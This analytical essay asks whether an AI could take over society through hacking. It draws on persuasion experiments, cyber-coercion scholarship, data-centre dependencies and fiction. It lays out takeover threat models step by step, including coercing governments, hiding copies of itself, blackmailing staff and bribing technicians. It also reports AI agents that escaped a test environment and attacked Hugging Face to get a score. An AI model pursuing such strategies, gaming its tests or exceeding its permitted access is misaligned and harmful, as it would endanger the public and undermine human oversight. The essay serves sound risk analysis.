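AI systems are better persuaders than the people who ran those Russian accounts. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than changes of opinion because they cost the giver something.

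*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier experiment by an overlapping team, measured how much AI can change people's opinions. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. When the researchers combined the methods that worked best, the AI shifted ratings by about 16 points on average compared with a control group. In a follow-up on some of the other conversations, around 40 per cent of the effect remained after a month. The models persuaded people mostly by making many factual claims, and the most persuasive models tended to be less accurate.

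Generous and his co-authors cite a Swiss study in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15 per cent of the time, and say that this is more than some elections would take to shift. The study doesn't show that AI could swing an election, because the AI would first have to get voters to listen. The Swiss researchers tested theirs on an internet forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, and participants in the British experiment had also agreed to a conversation.

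Suppose that an AI shifts everyone it talks to by 16 points, and that 40 per cent of this lasts until election day a month later. The average shift across all voters then depends on how many of them it reaches:

| Share of voters reached | Average shift straight afterwards | Average shift a month later |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |
| 50% | 8 points | 3.2 points |

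The figures in the table are points of agreement with a statement, not votes, and people usually change their choice of party less readily than their view of a single policy. But the table shows why reach matters. A covert network of fake accounts would struggle to hold long conversations with even 2 per cent of a country's voters, while a popular chatbot already talks to a large share of them, who come to it by choice. If such a chatbot began to push one candidate, it could plausibly decide a close election without any break-in, although its developer, journalists and rival candidates would all have reason to look for the bias.

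Experiments also usually leave out competing messages. Voters hear from opposing parties, newspapers and relatives, and each party can use its own AI. Equally good persuaders may cancel each other out, much as two expensive advertising campaigns do.

An AI that helped a candidate win an election by persuading voters would still not be in charge. The candidate would take office and have to answer to a civil service, a party and voters, and might never know that the AI had helped. To rule through persuasion, the AI would have to keep persuading that person and everyone who could replace them on every important decision, including whether to switch it off.

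## Whether control of computers becomes control of people

P4 is the premise that an AI's attacks, or the threat of them, make people give in. P5 is the premise that the AI can sustain itself without willing human labour. Nobody has seen an AI try to do either, but criminals have already tried to make a government obey them by hacking it.

In April 2022 the ransomware gang Conti encrypted computers at Costa Rica's finance ministry and demanded $10 million. When the government refused, the gang doubled the demand, urged Costa Ricans to protest, and said it meant to overthrow the government by cyberattack. Tax and customs systems were down for weeks. A new president, Rodrigo Chaves, took office in May, declared a national emergency and didn't pay. Conti had shut down by the end of June, and Chaves stayed in office.

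### What makes a threat work

Coercion means changing what people decide by hurting them or threatening to. According to *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2023), it works only if the target understands the demand and the penalty for refusing. The target also has to believe that the attacker can and will impose the penalty, and the penalty has to be worse than giving in. Finally, the target has to expect that if it complies, the attacker will hold back. Lonergan and Poznansky think this may be the hardest condition to meet.

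*The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) finds that hacking by itself has limited power to coerce, and that it works better alongside a state's other means of pressure. An AI relying on hacking alone would lack those other means.

Suppose an AI locks a country's payment system and demands that the government drop a bill requiring data centres to check their customers' identities. Ministers would need to know that the demand came from whoever locked the system, since pranksters and rival gangs might send their own. The AI could prove it by announcing when payments would resume in a particular town, then restoring them at that time. If it hid the fact that it was an AI, the government might blame a hostile state and retaliate against it, perhaps with sanctions or missiles.

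A government can refuse a hacker's demands even when the attack puts patients' lives at risk. In May 2021 the ransomware gang Conti encrypted the computers of Ireland's national health service and demanded about $20 million. Hospitals cancelled appointments and went back to paper. The government refused to pay, and about a week later the gang handed over the decryption tool for free, though it still threatened to publish patients' records. Restoring all the servers took four months and cost far more than the ransom.

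Refusing to pay can still make sense, because paying doesn't always end the demands. In 2024 the owner of Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States, paid hackers $22 million. Soon afterwards a second group demanded more money for the same stolen data.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters for P4. Suppose giving in to one demand costs a country $20 million, while refusing costs $100 million because the country has to rebuild the system and shut the attacker out. Paying once is cheaper than refusing, but if each payment has a probability *p* of being followed by another demand, a country that keeps paying will pay an average of 1/(1 − *p*) times.

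| Chance of another demand after each payment | Expected total cost of paying |
|---|---|
| 0% | $20 million |
| 50% | $40 million |
| 80% | $100 million |
| 95% | $400 million |

If *p* is above 80 per cent, refusing is cheaper. An attacker that wants to rule intends to go on making demands, so its *p* is close to 100 per cent, and a victim who understands this should refuse the first one. But if refusing doesn't get rid of the attacker, a country that would suffer $100 million of damage every time it refused would do better to pay $20 million each time. P4 therefore depends on P2, because people have a reason to keep obeying only if they can't end the threat by enduring the damage once.

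Ransomware gangs try to win their victims' trust by building a reputation for keeping their word. An AI could do the same by promptly releasing its first few victims' systems. But the more systems it seized to make its threats frightening, the harder it would be to believe that it would give them up. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion between states, calls this the "assurance dilemma".

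States have rarely managed to coerce one another by hacking. *Cyber Compellence* (Jensen, Valeriano and Maness, 2017) reviewed attempts between 2000 and 2014 and found that they won concessions only occasionally, usually when the United States was the attacker. An AI that could close every hospital in a country might succeed more often, since most of those operations were mild by comparison.

But much stronger weapons than hacking often fail to make governments give in too. Lonergan and Poznansky point out that Germany's bombing of London didn't make Britain give in, and that the United States dropped millions of tons of explosives during the Vietnam War and still lost. Sanctions probably helped bring Iran to an agreement in 2015, but they took years and needed many countries to take part. Lonergan and Poznansky add that governments keep trying weak forms of coercion because they lack better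 options. An AI might try coercion for the same reason, and its attempts could kill people even if nobody gave in.

### Proving the threat without losing it

An attacker who wants a threat to be believed has to show what it can do, but in hacking this can make the attack useless. *Swaggering in Cyberspace* (Neuman and Poznansky, 2016) gives the example of an attacker who threatens to open a dam's floodgates. The owner can then secure the controls or disconnect them from the internet, so the attacker can no longer carry out the threat. Showing a missile in a parade, by contrast, doesn't make it less dangerous. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) quotes Paul Nakasone, then the head of US Cyber Command, as saying that its hacking tools "rarely last 6 months".

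Neuman and Poznansky suggest a way round this. An attacker with many ways in can privately tell its victim about one of them. The victim can close that one but now has to worry about the rest, and it can give in without public humiliation. For a state, giving up a valuable exploit also shows determination, because the exploit cost a lot to develop. An AI that found new flaws every day could do this easily, but because it could easily replace the exploit, giving it up would show skill and not much determination.

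Jason Healey, who has worked on cybersecurity in the White House, thinks scholars exaggerate how quickly hackers lose access. In *The Lingering Power of Cyber Brandishing* (2023), he notes that organisations take an average of 75 days to contain a breach after detecting it. Nearly a year after programmers discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software, at least about a quarter of downloads were still of vulnerable versions.

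Healey is right that a threat can last for weeks after the attacker reveals it, which may be long enough to win a crisis, but ruling takes longer. Suppose an AI has 40 separate ways into a payment system and defenders, once alerted, close a quarter of the remaining ones each month. After a year it has about one left. To keep all 40, it would have to find ten new ones every month while the country's best specialists watched the system. An AI that satisfied P1 completely could do this, but current models have shown nothing close to this ability against strong defenders.

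Even a threat that people believe can win only limited concessions. Neuman and Poznansky are more optimistic than most scholars that hacking can coerce, but they say the United States wouldn't give up Hawaii to avoid a blackout, and that Taiwan probably wouldn't surrender its sovereignty to prevent a train derailment. They expect such threats to win smaller concessions. Giving an AI permanent control of all collective decisions would be a far bigger concession than giving up Hawaii.

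### Retaliating against something with no country

A state that hacks another state has cities, soldiers and bank accounts that its victim can threaten in return. An AI may have none of these, so a government couldn't deter it in the usual way. Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, examines the related problem of attackers who leave no "return address". He argues that victims don't always need to know who attacked them, because coercion involves a demand, and the demand reveals something the attacker values, which the victim can then threaten.

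In the payments example, an AI that doesn't want data centres to check identities probably rents servers under false names. The government could close every account whose owner it couldn't verify, without first working out which ones belonged to the AI. This would also hurt honest customers. Blagden acknowledges the same problem with states retaliating against interests that several countries share.

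His argument is weaker for an AI than for a state, because we know less about what an AI would mind losing. At Hugging Face, some agents risked their own prospects for the group's benefit, so threatening individual copies might achieve little. Threatening the computers that all the copies need would be more promising. It also doesn't depend on the AI feeling fear or changing its mind, because a copy can't do anything without a computer.

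An AI with no country would lack the taxes, soldiers, and place for factories that a country gives its government, which is why Karnofsky's AIs wanted a headquarters. But once an AI had a headquarters, its enemies would know where to attack.

### Power, cooling, repairs and chips

An AI needs people for more than their obedience. The times below are rough estimates for a large data centre.

| What a model needs | Who provides it | How soon the machines stop without it |
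|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Technicians, power companies and sometimes water companies | Minutes to hours |
| Electricity | Grid workers, and drivers who deliver fuel for backup generators | Often a day or two, once the generators take over |
| Repairs | Data-centre technicians | Gradually, over months and years |
| New chips | Factories and their suppliers in many countries | Over several years, as old chips fail |

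Cooling failures need the most urgent repairs. In July 2022 a heatwave overwhelmed the cooling at Google and Oracle data centres in London, and both companies had to shut down some machines. Hackers could also cause a cooling failure, but somebody has to be in the building to fix it.

Processors also fail often. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and faults in the processors or their memory caused more than half of the stoppages. A restart is enough to fix some faults, but a technician has to replace a part to fix others. If 9 per cent of processors failed permanently each year and nobody replaced them, 62 per cent would still work after five years and 39 per cent after ten. An AI could therefore keep running for years without new processors, but only if people kept the power and cooling going.

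An AI that depended on human labour might still gain control of people, because every human ruler depends on other people's labour too. A dictator can't run a power station or grow his own food. He rules because each worker fears the police, and each policeman expects the others to follow orders. Even if they would all prefer to disobey, they may find it too dangerous to go first.

An AI might exploit the difficulty people have in coordinating against a dictator. It could pay one technician well, threaten another with stolen secrets, and leave both unsure what their colleagues would do. It would need cooperation only from enough people at each data centre it used, not from the whole population. But a dictator can have someone arrested. To do that, an AI would need people or robots to make the arrest, and it would need them before the technicians stopped cooperating. Hacking wouldn't provide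 them, except where police already act on whatever their computers show.

### Dullien's objection

Thomas Dullien, a security researcher also known as Halvar Flake, has made his career finding software flaws, but he doubts that control of software would give an AI sudden power over the physical world. His essay *Someone is wrong on the internet (AGI Doom edition)* (Dullien, 2024) responds to an interview in which Yudkowsky describes an AI that gains an immense technological lead and persuades people to build something that kills everyone. The essay is rude about the people who believe such stories, but its argument, which is mostly about manufacturing, is worth considering.

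Dullien first argues that much practical knowledge has never been written down. Nobody becomes a good chef by reading cookbooks. He once spent an evening with another mathematician trying to make a biased coin, which appears in many probability exercises, and found it very hard to get one that landed on one side even 52 per cent of the time. An AI that had only read about biased coins would not know how hard they are to make.

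He applies the point to chips. He thinks it safe to assume that Chinese state hackers have stolen every document on the major chipmakers' computers, yet China still couldn't make the most advanced chips because it didn't know how to run the process. He gives no evidence for the scale of the theft, and export controls on chipmaking machines also explain some of China's difficulty. But the example is a good one for P5, because the hackers may have taken everything that hacking can take and still didn't have the factory.

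Second, he argues that experiments take time. Intelligence alone doesn't reveal how a new material will behave, and a wafer of chips takes five to eight weeks or longer to make. An AI that needed 20 rounds of trial and error, at six weeks each, would spend more than two years on them however fast it thought.

The third concerns conflict. Military planners use random numbers in war games because moves often fail. Nearly every useful move also gives the opponent an opening. Dullien finds it baffling that the AI in takeover stories gets through a long series of moves without anyone noticing. If an AI had to make 20 moves, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of escaping notice, it would have only a 36 per cent chance of making them all unnoticed. He expects a real conflict to be long, with many chances for people to respond.

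These objections apply much less to hacking itself. Dullien says that software is unusual because its theory is close to its practice. An AI can run a copy of a program, attack it a million times and see at once what works, without waiting for a factory. This is one reason AI has improved so quickly at hacking, and why that improvement is a poor guide to how well it would run an economy. His argument hardly affects P1 and bears mainly on P3 and P5.

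### Replies to Dullien

Dullien considers only sudden takeovers, and the simplest reply is that an AI could take ten years, which would let it run its experiments, wait for good opportunities and avoid any move that looked suspicious. But waiting has its own risks. Developers replace their models often, so an AI's owner might switch it off and install a successor with different goals before it acted. Defenders would also improve, and each extra year would give somebody another chance to find the AI.

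An AI could also get practical knowledge by hiring people who have it. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, did this in 2017, when it recruited Liang Mong-song, a former research director at the leading Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. By 2022, SMIC was making chips that analysts considered about two generations behind the best. Hiring him achieved much that stolen documents apparently had not. But SMIC is a real company with buildings, permits and Dutch machines, and its engineers knew who they worked for. An AI would need a front company, and would depend on thousands of employees and suppliers never asking who owned it.

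Dullien asks how quickly a superintelligent sperm whale could devise and carry out a plan to kill humanity if it knew everything humans have written and had a keyboard for sending emails. He thinks it would obviously fail, because whales have no hands. But a whale that could write convincing emails and open a bank account could pay people to act for it, just as many company directors rely on employees to make products they never touch themselves. Its main difficulty would be keeping people working for it once they learned what it wanted.

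The third reply is that machines are taking over more of the work. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc has long had production lines where robots make parts for other robots for up to 30 days with nobody in the building. People still bring the materials and repair what breaks. If robots did those jobs too, an AI would need far fewer helpers, and Dullien's point about unwritten skills would be much weaker because the machines would have those skills. This reply is about a future economy, so it doesn't support the claim that an AI could take over soon.

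### What authors add to hacking

Most authors who describe a takeover accept that hacking leaves gaps, and they fill these with other means.

Money and human allies help most with P5, because paid technicians can look after data centres. They also help with P3 when someone has to carry a memory stick into a building. Recruiting these people online counts as hacking alone only in the broad sense of "hacking".

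Persuasion helps mainly with P4, since people who agree with an AI don't have to be frightened into obeying it. In some experiments, AI systems already persuade better than human experts. Persuasion could also partly repair P5, because technicians who believe in the cause would work willingly, and P5 is no longer needed if enough people do. Persuasion too counts only in the broad sense.

Robots would repair P5 directly and strengthen P3. Hijacking existing robots is hacking even in the strict sense, but having new ones built requires factories and buyers of parts, so it is hacking in the broad sense at most. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, Amodei suggests in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that a hostile group of AIs could build an army of robots or take over connected infrastructure even if it couldn't get people to do its bidding.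 Taking over infrastructure requires no human helpers at first, but building the army does unless robots already run the mines, factories and power stations. Relying on a robot army therefore assumes much of what P5 is supposed to establish.

An AI could substitute a biological weapon for P4 by killing the people who would otherwise resist. But this would add a new weapon, so it wouldn't be hacking alone in either sense. It would also kill the workers whom the AI has to replace under P5.

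The remaining addition is authority that institutions have already given to an AI. In September 2025, for example, Albania's prime minister gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and said it would handle public tenders. Such authority can repair P1 and P2, because the AI has access without breaking in and its owner pays for the computers. It also helps with P4 and P5, because staff are used to following the AI's instructions. Using such authority is not hacking in either sense.

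*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes how such authority might grow inside an AI company. In its scenario, a model speeds up research and wins employees' trust with useful scientific ideas. It then helps its allies explain why they should have more power and why colleagues who want stricter safety rules shouldn't be trusted. The model is also good at finding software flaws, and the safety team fears that it could break out. But the people who want to keep it running may be more useful to it than the flaws, because they can overrule the safety team.

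The best argument that strict hacking could control people also rests on authority. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many of them because a faulty accounting program called Horizon showed money as missing. Some went to prison. The accused protested that the figures were wrong, but managers, lawyers and judges trusted the computer, and some of those convicted took more than twenty years to clear their names.

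No hacker was involved in the Post Office case, but one who could change such records might have had the same people punished without persuading or threatening anyone. The victims objected for years, which counts against the claim that people stop obeying forged instructions once the victims object. The case is a limited model for ruling a country, because the accused mostly faced the Post Office alone, and the Post Office had its own reasons to defend its software. An attacker who tried to jail a finance minister with a false record would face someone who could order an audit. Forged records might therefore control many isolated people for a long time, but they would work worst against those who make a country's collective decisions.

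### Ten per cent of the world's servers for a month

Suppose an AI gains control of a tenth of the world's servers and can hold them for a month. This is far beyond anything that has happened. If the world has 100 million servers, which is a rough guess, the AI has 10 million.

The AI is assumed to have reached the first two levels, breaking in and holding many machines. If one in 50 of the captured servers has eight AI processors, the AI can run about 100,000 copies of a model with a trillion parameters. Renting those processors for the month, at the $3 an hour assumed earlier, would cost about $3.5 billion.

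The AI would also have some access to most large organisations. If a bank's payment service needs 20 servers and the AI holds a random tenth of all servers, there is an 88 per cent chance that it holds at least one of them, which may be enough to interrupt payments or steal passwords. Changing the bank's records without detection is harder. If the bank keeps three separate copies and compares them, the chance that the AI holds all three is only one in a thousand. A real attacker would choose its targets and so do better than these figures, but disrupting a service would still be easier than secretly running it.

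The AI could certainly reach the third level, large-scale damage. Wiping all 10 million servers on the same day would probably be the most destructive cyberattack in history. Hospitals would lose records, shops couldn't take cards, and people would die. But the AI would also have destroyed everything it held, apart from any copies hidden elsewhere. If it instead wiped half of the servers and threatened to wipe the rest, the owners of the remaining servers would have an urgent reason to switch them off.

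At the fourth level, what the AI could get depends on what it asks for. Thousands of companies would probably pay to have their data back, as many do now. A government might delay a law or leave a particular data centre running while it looked for a way out. If the AI demanded command of the police or the army, ministers would have good reason to choose a month of chaos over permanent subjection. They wouldn't know that the AI's hold would end after a month, which would help the AI, but they would know that the owners could disconnect the servers, even if doing so was very expensive.

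People could respond long before they had found every intruder. Hospitals could go back to paper, as Ireland's did. Cloud companies could shut down whole groups of machines and restart them from clean copies, beginning with those that ran AI models. Governments could disconnect networks. On Healey's figure of 75 days to contain a breach, many organisations would still be cleaning up after the month ended, but cutting the AI off from its best processors would take much less time than removing it from everywhere.

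The AI would therefore do best to make no demands. It could spend the month copying passwords, stealing money, reading politicians' mail and hiding copies of itself on machines that nobody checks. Some of that would survive efforts to remove the AI. Healey notes that three months after the discovery of the SolarWinds intrusion, in which Russian spies entered US government networks through a software supplier, officials could say only that they had "largely" removed the spies.

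By the start of the second month, the AI would have lost most of its servers but might have billions of dollars and a large collection of secrets. From then on it would have to pay, deceive and blackmail people, as Karnofsky's AIs do, and this counts as hacking alone only in the broad sense. It could corrupt a company or a weak government that way. To reach the fifth level, it would still need people to enforce its decisions and technicians to keep it running. Both groups could stop working for it unless it had replaced them with machines or some institution had already put it in charge of them.

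## Whether the comic-book picture of AI hacking is fair

Greg Notch was making a common objection when he complained that anyone can invent a plot about a malicious swarm. Many people suspect that the fear of AI hacking comes from films and comic books. They picture a single hostile mind that gets into every computer almost at once, steals nuclear launch codes, and loses when a hero finds its off switch.

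### What happens in the films

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain with its own reactor. Colossus discovers a similar Soviet machine and asks for a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, each computer fires a missile, and the governments hurry to restore the connection. The computers merge, have their opponents killed, and gain lasting rule over the world. Colossus doesn't have to hack anything, because its makers gave it the missiles and people obey for fear that it will use them.

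Skynet, in the *Terminator* films, also starts with authority people gave it. The American military puts it in charge of nuclear weapons, and it starts a war when its operators try to switch it off. In *WarGames* (1983), the hacker is a teenage boy who breaks into a military computer, thinking it belongs to a games company. The military has connected the computer to its missile silos because human crews might refuse to launch. The computer can't tell his game from a real war and tries to work out the launch codes by itself.

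*Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), which Marvel adapted from its comics, is closer to the popular picture. Ultron escapes into the internet and goes after the nuclear launch codes. Another AI keeps changing them, so he builds robots and tries to drop a city on the Earth instead. In the *Mission: Impossible* films of 2023 and 2025, an AI called the Entity takes over the world's nuclear arsenals through computer networks. But it also relies on an assassin and a cult of human followers, and it plans to survive the nuclear war in a bunker in South Africa.

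The comic-book picture is a little unfair even to the films. Strictly speaking, none of these AIs takes over by hacking alone, and not all of them have an off switch. In *Terminator 3* (2003), the hero goes looking for Skynet's central computer and learns that there isn't one, because Skynet runs on machines everywhere.

### Planning for one plot

Bruce Schneier calls a scary story that would make a good film a "movie-plot threat", which he defined in New Internationalist as an "overly specific attack scenario". He objects to how people respond to such stories. Schneier (2005), in *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, gives the example of airports that made passengers take off their shoes because one man had hidden a bomb in his. Defending against a particular plot works only if the defenders guess right. If a country spends billions protecting its subways and terrorists bomb a bus, it has wasted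 the money.

Suppose there are 50 equally attractive targets and a government makes one of them completely safe. If the attacker picks a target at random, the chance of a successful attack falls by 2 per cent. If the attacker can see which one is safe and choose another, the chance doesn't fall at all. The government would do better to spend the money on emergency crews that reduce the damage from any attack by a tenth.

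Schneier's argument in *Movie-Plot Threats in the Guardian* assumes that attackers can switch targets with no extra effort. This is nearly true of an AI that wants processors, because one company's servers are as good as another's, but much less true of an AI that wants to wreck machinery. Stuxnet's makers, for example, couldn't have turned it against a power station without repeating most of their work. Protecting particular plants therefore makes more sense than protecting particular servers. Schneier also thinks that some high-profile targets deserve special attention, and nuclear command is surely one of them.

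His objection is sound advice on what to defend, but it doesn't show that an attack is unlikely, and he never claimed it did.

### Treating stories as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about AI for over twenty years and has often had to explain that he doesn't mean *The Terminator*. His essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) criticises people who draw conclusions about the real world from fiction. Screenwriters choose events because they are exciting. Bostrom pointed out that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without a fight, even if that is more likely than a heroic victory over robots.

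A story also follows a single course of events, while a forecaster has to spread probability over many. Suppose a story has ten details, each of which could just as easily have gone the other way. There are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible versions. Each yes-or-no clue rules out half of those remaining, so it would take eight clues to get down to four. Only then would it be worth asking about this version in particular. Yudkowsky complains that people who ask whether the future will be like *The Matrix* single out that story without first gathering the evidence to narrow the possibilities.

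Judging AI by science fiction can make people too sceptical as well as too frightened. Yudkowsky says that making everyone start by refuting *The Terminator* would be one of the most effective ways to corrupt the debate. Someone who has shown that robots with guns are implausible may feel they have answered concerns about AI in general.

A film can pass on real evidence if its writers consulted somebody who knew the facts. The writers of *WarGames* asked the computer scientist Willis Ware whether a hacker could really telephone the computer of NORAD, the American air-defence command. *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) reports that Ware had helped design the software for NORAD's computer. He told the writers that it was supposed to be closed to outsiders, but that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a way in. His answer is good evidence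 about NORAD's security, and the film does not make it any stronger.

### Why detail makes a story convincing

Adding details to a prediction can make it sound more likely, but can only lower its actual probability. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this error, called the conjunction fallacy, in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one experiment, they asked a group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The second group gave a higher probability on average, even though an invasion of Poland was only one of many events that could lead to a suspension.

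The Daily Mail's apocalypse has the same structure, going from a blackout to vanished money to a nuclear launch. If the blackout has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and each later event has a 50 per cent chance of following the one before it, the whole story has a 2.5 per cent chance. Readers may still find it more believable than a prediction of nuclear war alone, because each event seems to explain the next.

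But a detailed story can give people a good reason to change their minds. Someone who thinks a power company is safe because its control room is offline may not have considered that an AI could bribe an engineer. After hearing a story in which that happens, they should consider sabotage more likely. They would be mistaken only if they thought sabotage by a bribed engineer was more likely than sabotage of any kind.

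### Scenarios by people who warn of AI

All three criticisms also apply to scenarios by AI researchers. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI development in detail, mostly month by month. In it, China steals an American model, and one of the two endings is human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an escaped model in their book. At least one reader has accused Yudkowsky himself of generalising from fictional evidence, over a dialogue in which he wrote both sides.

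Defenders of these scenarios usually say that they are meant to illustrate a claim, not prove it. Yudkowsky and Soares present their story as one way that events might go, and argue for their conclusion separately. Kokotajlo and his co-authors compare their work to war games, which are useful even though no real war follows the script. Writing out a whole sequence of events forces authors to notice gaps that a general statement would hide. Steinhardt also estimated the probability that something like each of his stories was possible, which partly answers the complaint that stories have no probabilities.

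This defence works when somebody says they can't imagine how an AI could do any harm, because one coherent example is enough to answer that. It fails if a reader's confidence comes mostly from the story. One way to check is to remove the story and see what arguments remain. There is still plenty of support for the claim that AI agents could break into companies without being asked, including the break-in at Hugging Face, but almost no support for the claim that an AI could rule by hacking in the strict sense.

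Anthony Aguirre's account of an escaping AI avoids the conjunction fallacy fairly well because it allows for alternatives at several steps. In the Gulf News version, the AI either pays for its servers or uses them unnoticed, then spreads either by hacking more hardware or by getting hold of money such as Bitcoin. These alternatives make the account more likely, though each further step still makes it less likely. He also concedes that an AI might have no clear motive to attack a hospital, and finds it easier to imagine people using AI to do so for ransom or political advantage.

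Critics use invented stories too. Thomas Dullien's example of a sperm whale with a keyboard illustrates his view that thinking isn't enough well, but it is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence that he is right.

### The films and the events of July 2026

The best-documented case to compare with the films is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

| Feature | The usual film version | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Resemblance |
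|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Survival, power or contempt for people | Mainly a good score on a test | Slight |
| Number of agents | One mind | About 1,200 on a message board, some 700 of them in the attack | Slight |
| Secrecy | The AI hides until it is ready | More than 70,000 messages and files left on OpenAI's server, but OpenAI took days to connect the agents with the attack | Partial |
| Coordination | One will controls everything | Requests, assignments and volunteers, with at least one refusal | Partial |
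| Speed | Seconds or minutes | Days to find a way in, then under 13 hours from one machine to several groups of machines | Partial |
| Targets | Missiles, power grids and everything else | One company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI itself | Slight |
| How it was stopped | A hero destroys the central computer | Something shut down many agents at once, and staff at two companies dealt with the rest | Partial |

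AI hacking most resembles fiction in some of the ways that used to sound most far-fetched, such as agents escaping from a sealed environment and organising an attack without a human leader. Even the sudden shutdown on 12 July was a bit like throwing an off switch, except that it didn't stop all of the agents.

The biggest difference from the comic-book picture is the motive. The agents broke into Hugging Face's computers to get the score, while a film villain would have wanted to keep control of them. Vishal Misra told Gulf News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the break-in negligence and not a case of a super-capable AI going rogue.

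*WarGames* is the film that comes closest to what happened. Its computer is trying to win a game, much as OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and in both cases this leads to an attack on the real world that nobody asked for. Unlike the film's computer, the agents had no access to missiles. In February 2026, before the break-in, Axios suggested that the future might look more like the accidental crisis in *WarGames* than like Skynet.

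This comparison also suggests that the comic-book picture could be dangerous in practice, because people who expect an evil mind may not be alarmed by agents that politely ask one another for help with a test. When OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm in June, staff correctly traced it to a test and let the test continue.

### How *WarGames* changed American policy

President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's writers, had arranged the screening. He had known the Reagans since childhood, according to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*. Four days later, Reagan described the plot to a meeting of advisers and members of Congress, some of whom tried not to smile. He asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether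 something like it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think."

In September 1984 Reagan signed the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, a directive warning that foreign nations were already exploiting computer systems extensively and that terrorists and criminals could do so too. It gave the director of the NSA a leading role in protecting these systems. Congress later passed a law overriding the directive because Representative Jack Brooks and others didn't want a spy agency overseeing Americans' computers.

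The film also influenced the first federal law against hacking. Members of Congress watched clips from it at hearings, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018). The provisions they passed in 1984 developed into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is still the main American law on the subject.

The film got a president to ask a question that specialists had been trying to raise for years, but its influence is easy to overstate. Reagan's directive doesn't mention the film, and the directive replaced an earlier one on protecting telecommunications. Ware had warned about networked computers in 1967. As Kaplan explains, Vessey could answer within a week because a Pentagon official, Donald Latham, already knew about the problem. The NSA had long been hacking the Soviet Union and China, and Latham expected them to do the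 same to the United States.

Reagan's other famous debt to science fiction turned out worse. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space, partly in words taken from reports by a council led by the novelists Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle. The government spent billions of dollars on it and got very little that could stop a missile. New America reports that he consulted his own experts hardly at all before announcing it. After *WarGames*, he asked an expert first. That difference probably mattered more than how realistic either story was. (The expert wasn't disinterested, though. Latham had worked for the NSA, and he was the main author of the directive that expanded its role.)

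Journalists can also exaggerate a film's influence. When President Joe Biden signed an order on AI in October 2023, his aide Bruce Reed said that he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* together. If Biden hadn't already been worried, Reed said, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Fortune (2023) reported this remark alongside Biden's meetings with scientists. Two days later, another Fortune article said the film's AI had "helped inspire" the order, although Reed's remark implies that Biden was worried before he saw the film.

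### Graphic novels for the US Army

The US Army commissions fiction about hacking. Its Cyber Institute, at the West Point military academy, worked with the futurist Brian David Johnson on four short graphic novels set in 2027. In *These Army Graphic Novels Predict the Future of Cyber Warfare*, Scott describes one called *Engineering a Traitor*, in which a militia uses AI to choose the news that an army engineer sees and takes over his relatives' social media accounts to isolate him. He eventually confides security information to a "friend" online, which the militia uses in a missile attack on Houston.

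In *Silent Ruin* (2018), Russian hackers use a software flaw to take over two American tanks in Eastern Europe, and Russian troops then advance on an American consulate. According to Vice's *The U.S. Army Created a Comic Book About Being Attacked*, the institute meant the story to be realistic, although a disclaimer says it doesn't represent government policy.

The institute's information-warfare team spent a year with Arizona State University on the research behind a longer book, *Invisible Force* (2020), which the university's Threatcasting Lab has put online. *Invisible Force* depicts an influence operation in which an invented country, Donovia, spreads false reports that American and French soldiers have raided an ancient shrine in neighbouring Atropia, and tells mothers in a refugee camp that a vaccine is dangerous.

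In all three stories, people use computers against other people and combine hacking with persuasion or soldiers. That is much closer to what information-warfare units have done than anything in *Age of Ultron*. Johnson says he wants to get people talking about what they could do to prevent such futures. The novelists Peter Singer and August Cole, who introduce *Invisible Force*, call this method "useful fiction" and stress that it starts from research. They also report that more Marines read the Marine Corps' science fiction than any of its official strategy documents. That readership is a real advantage, but it doesn't show that the stories are accurate.

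Stories like these can still focus too much attention on one plot. An officer who remembered *Silent Ruin* might worry most about hijacked tanks, but when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its hackers disabled satellite modems and later broke into security cameras. Schneier objects to building defences around a single plot, but he doesn't object to telling stories, and he contributed a commentary on computer security in general to *Invisible Force*.

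### Two opposite mistakes

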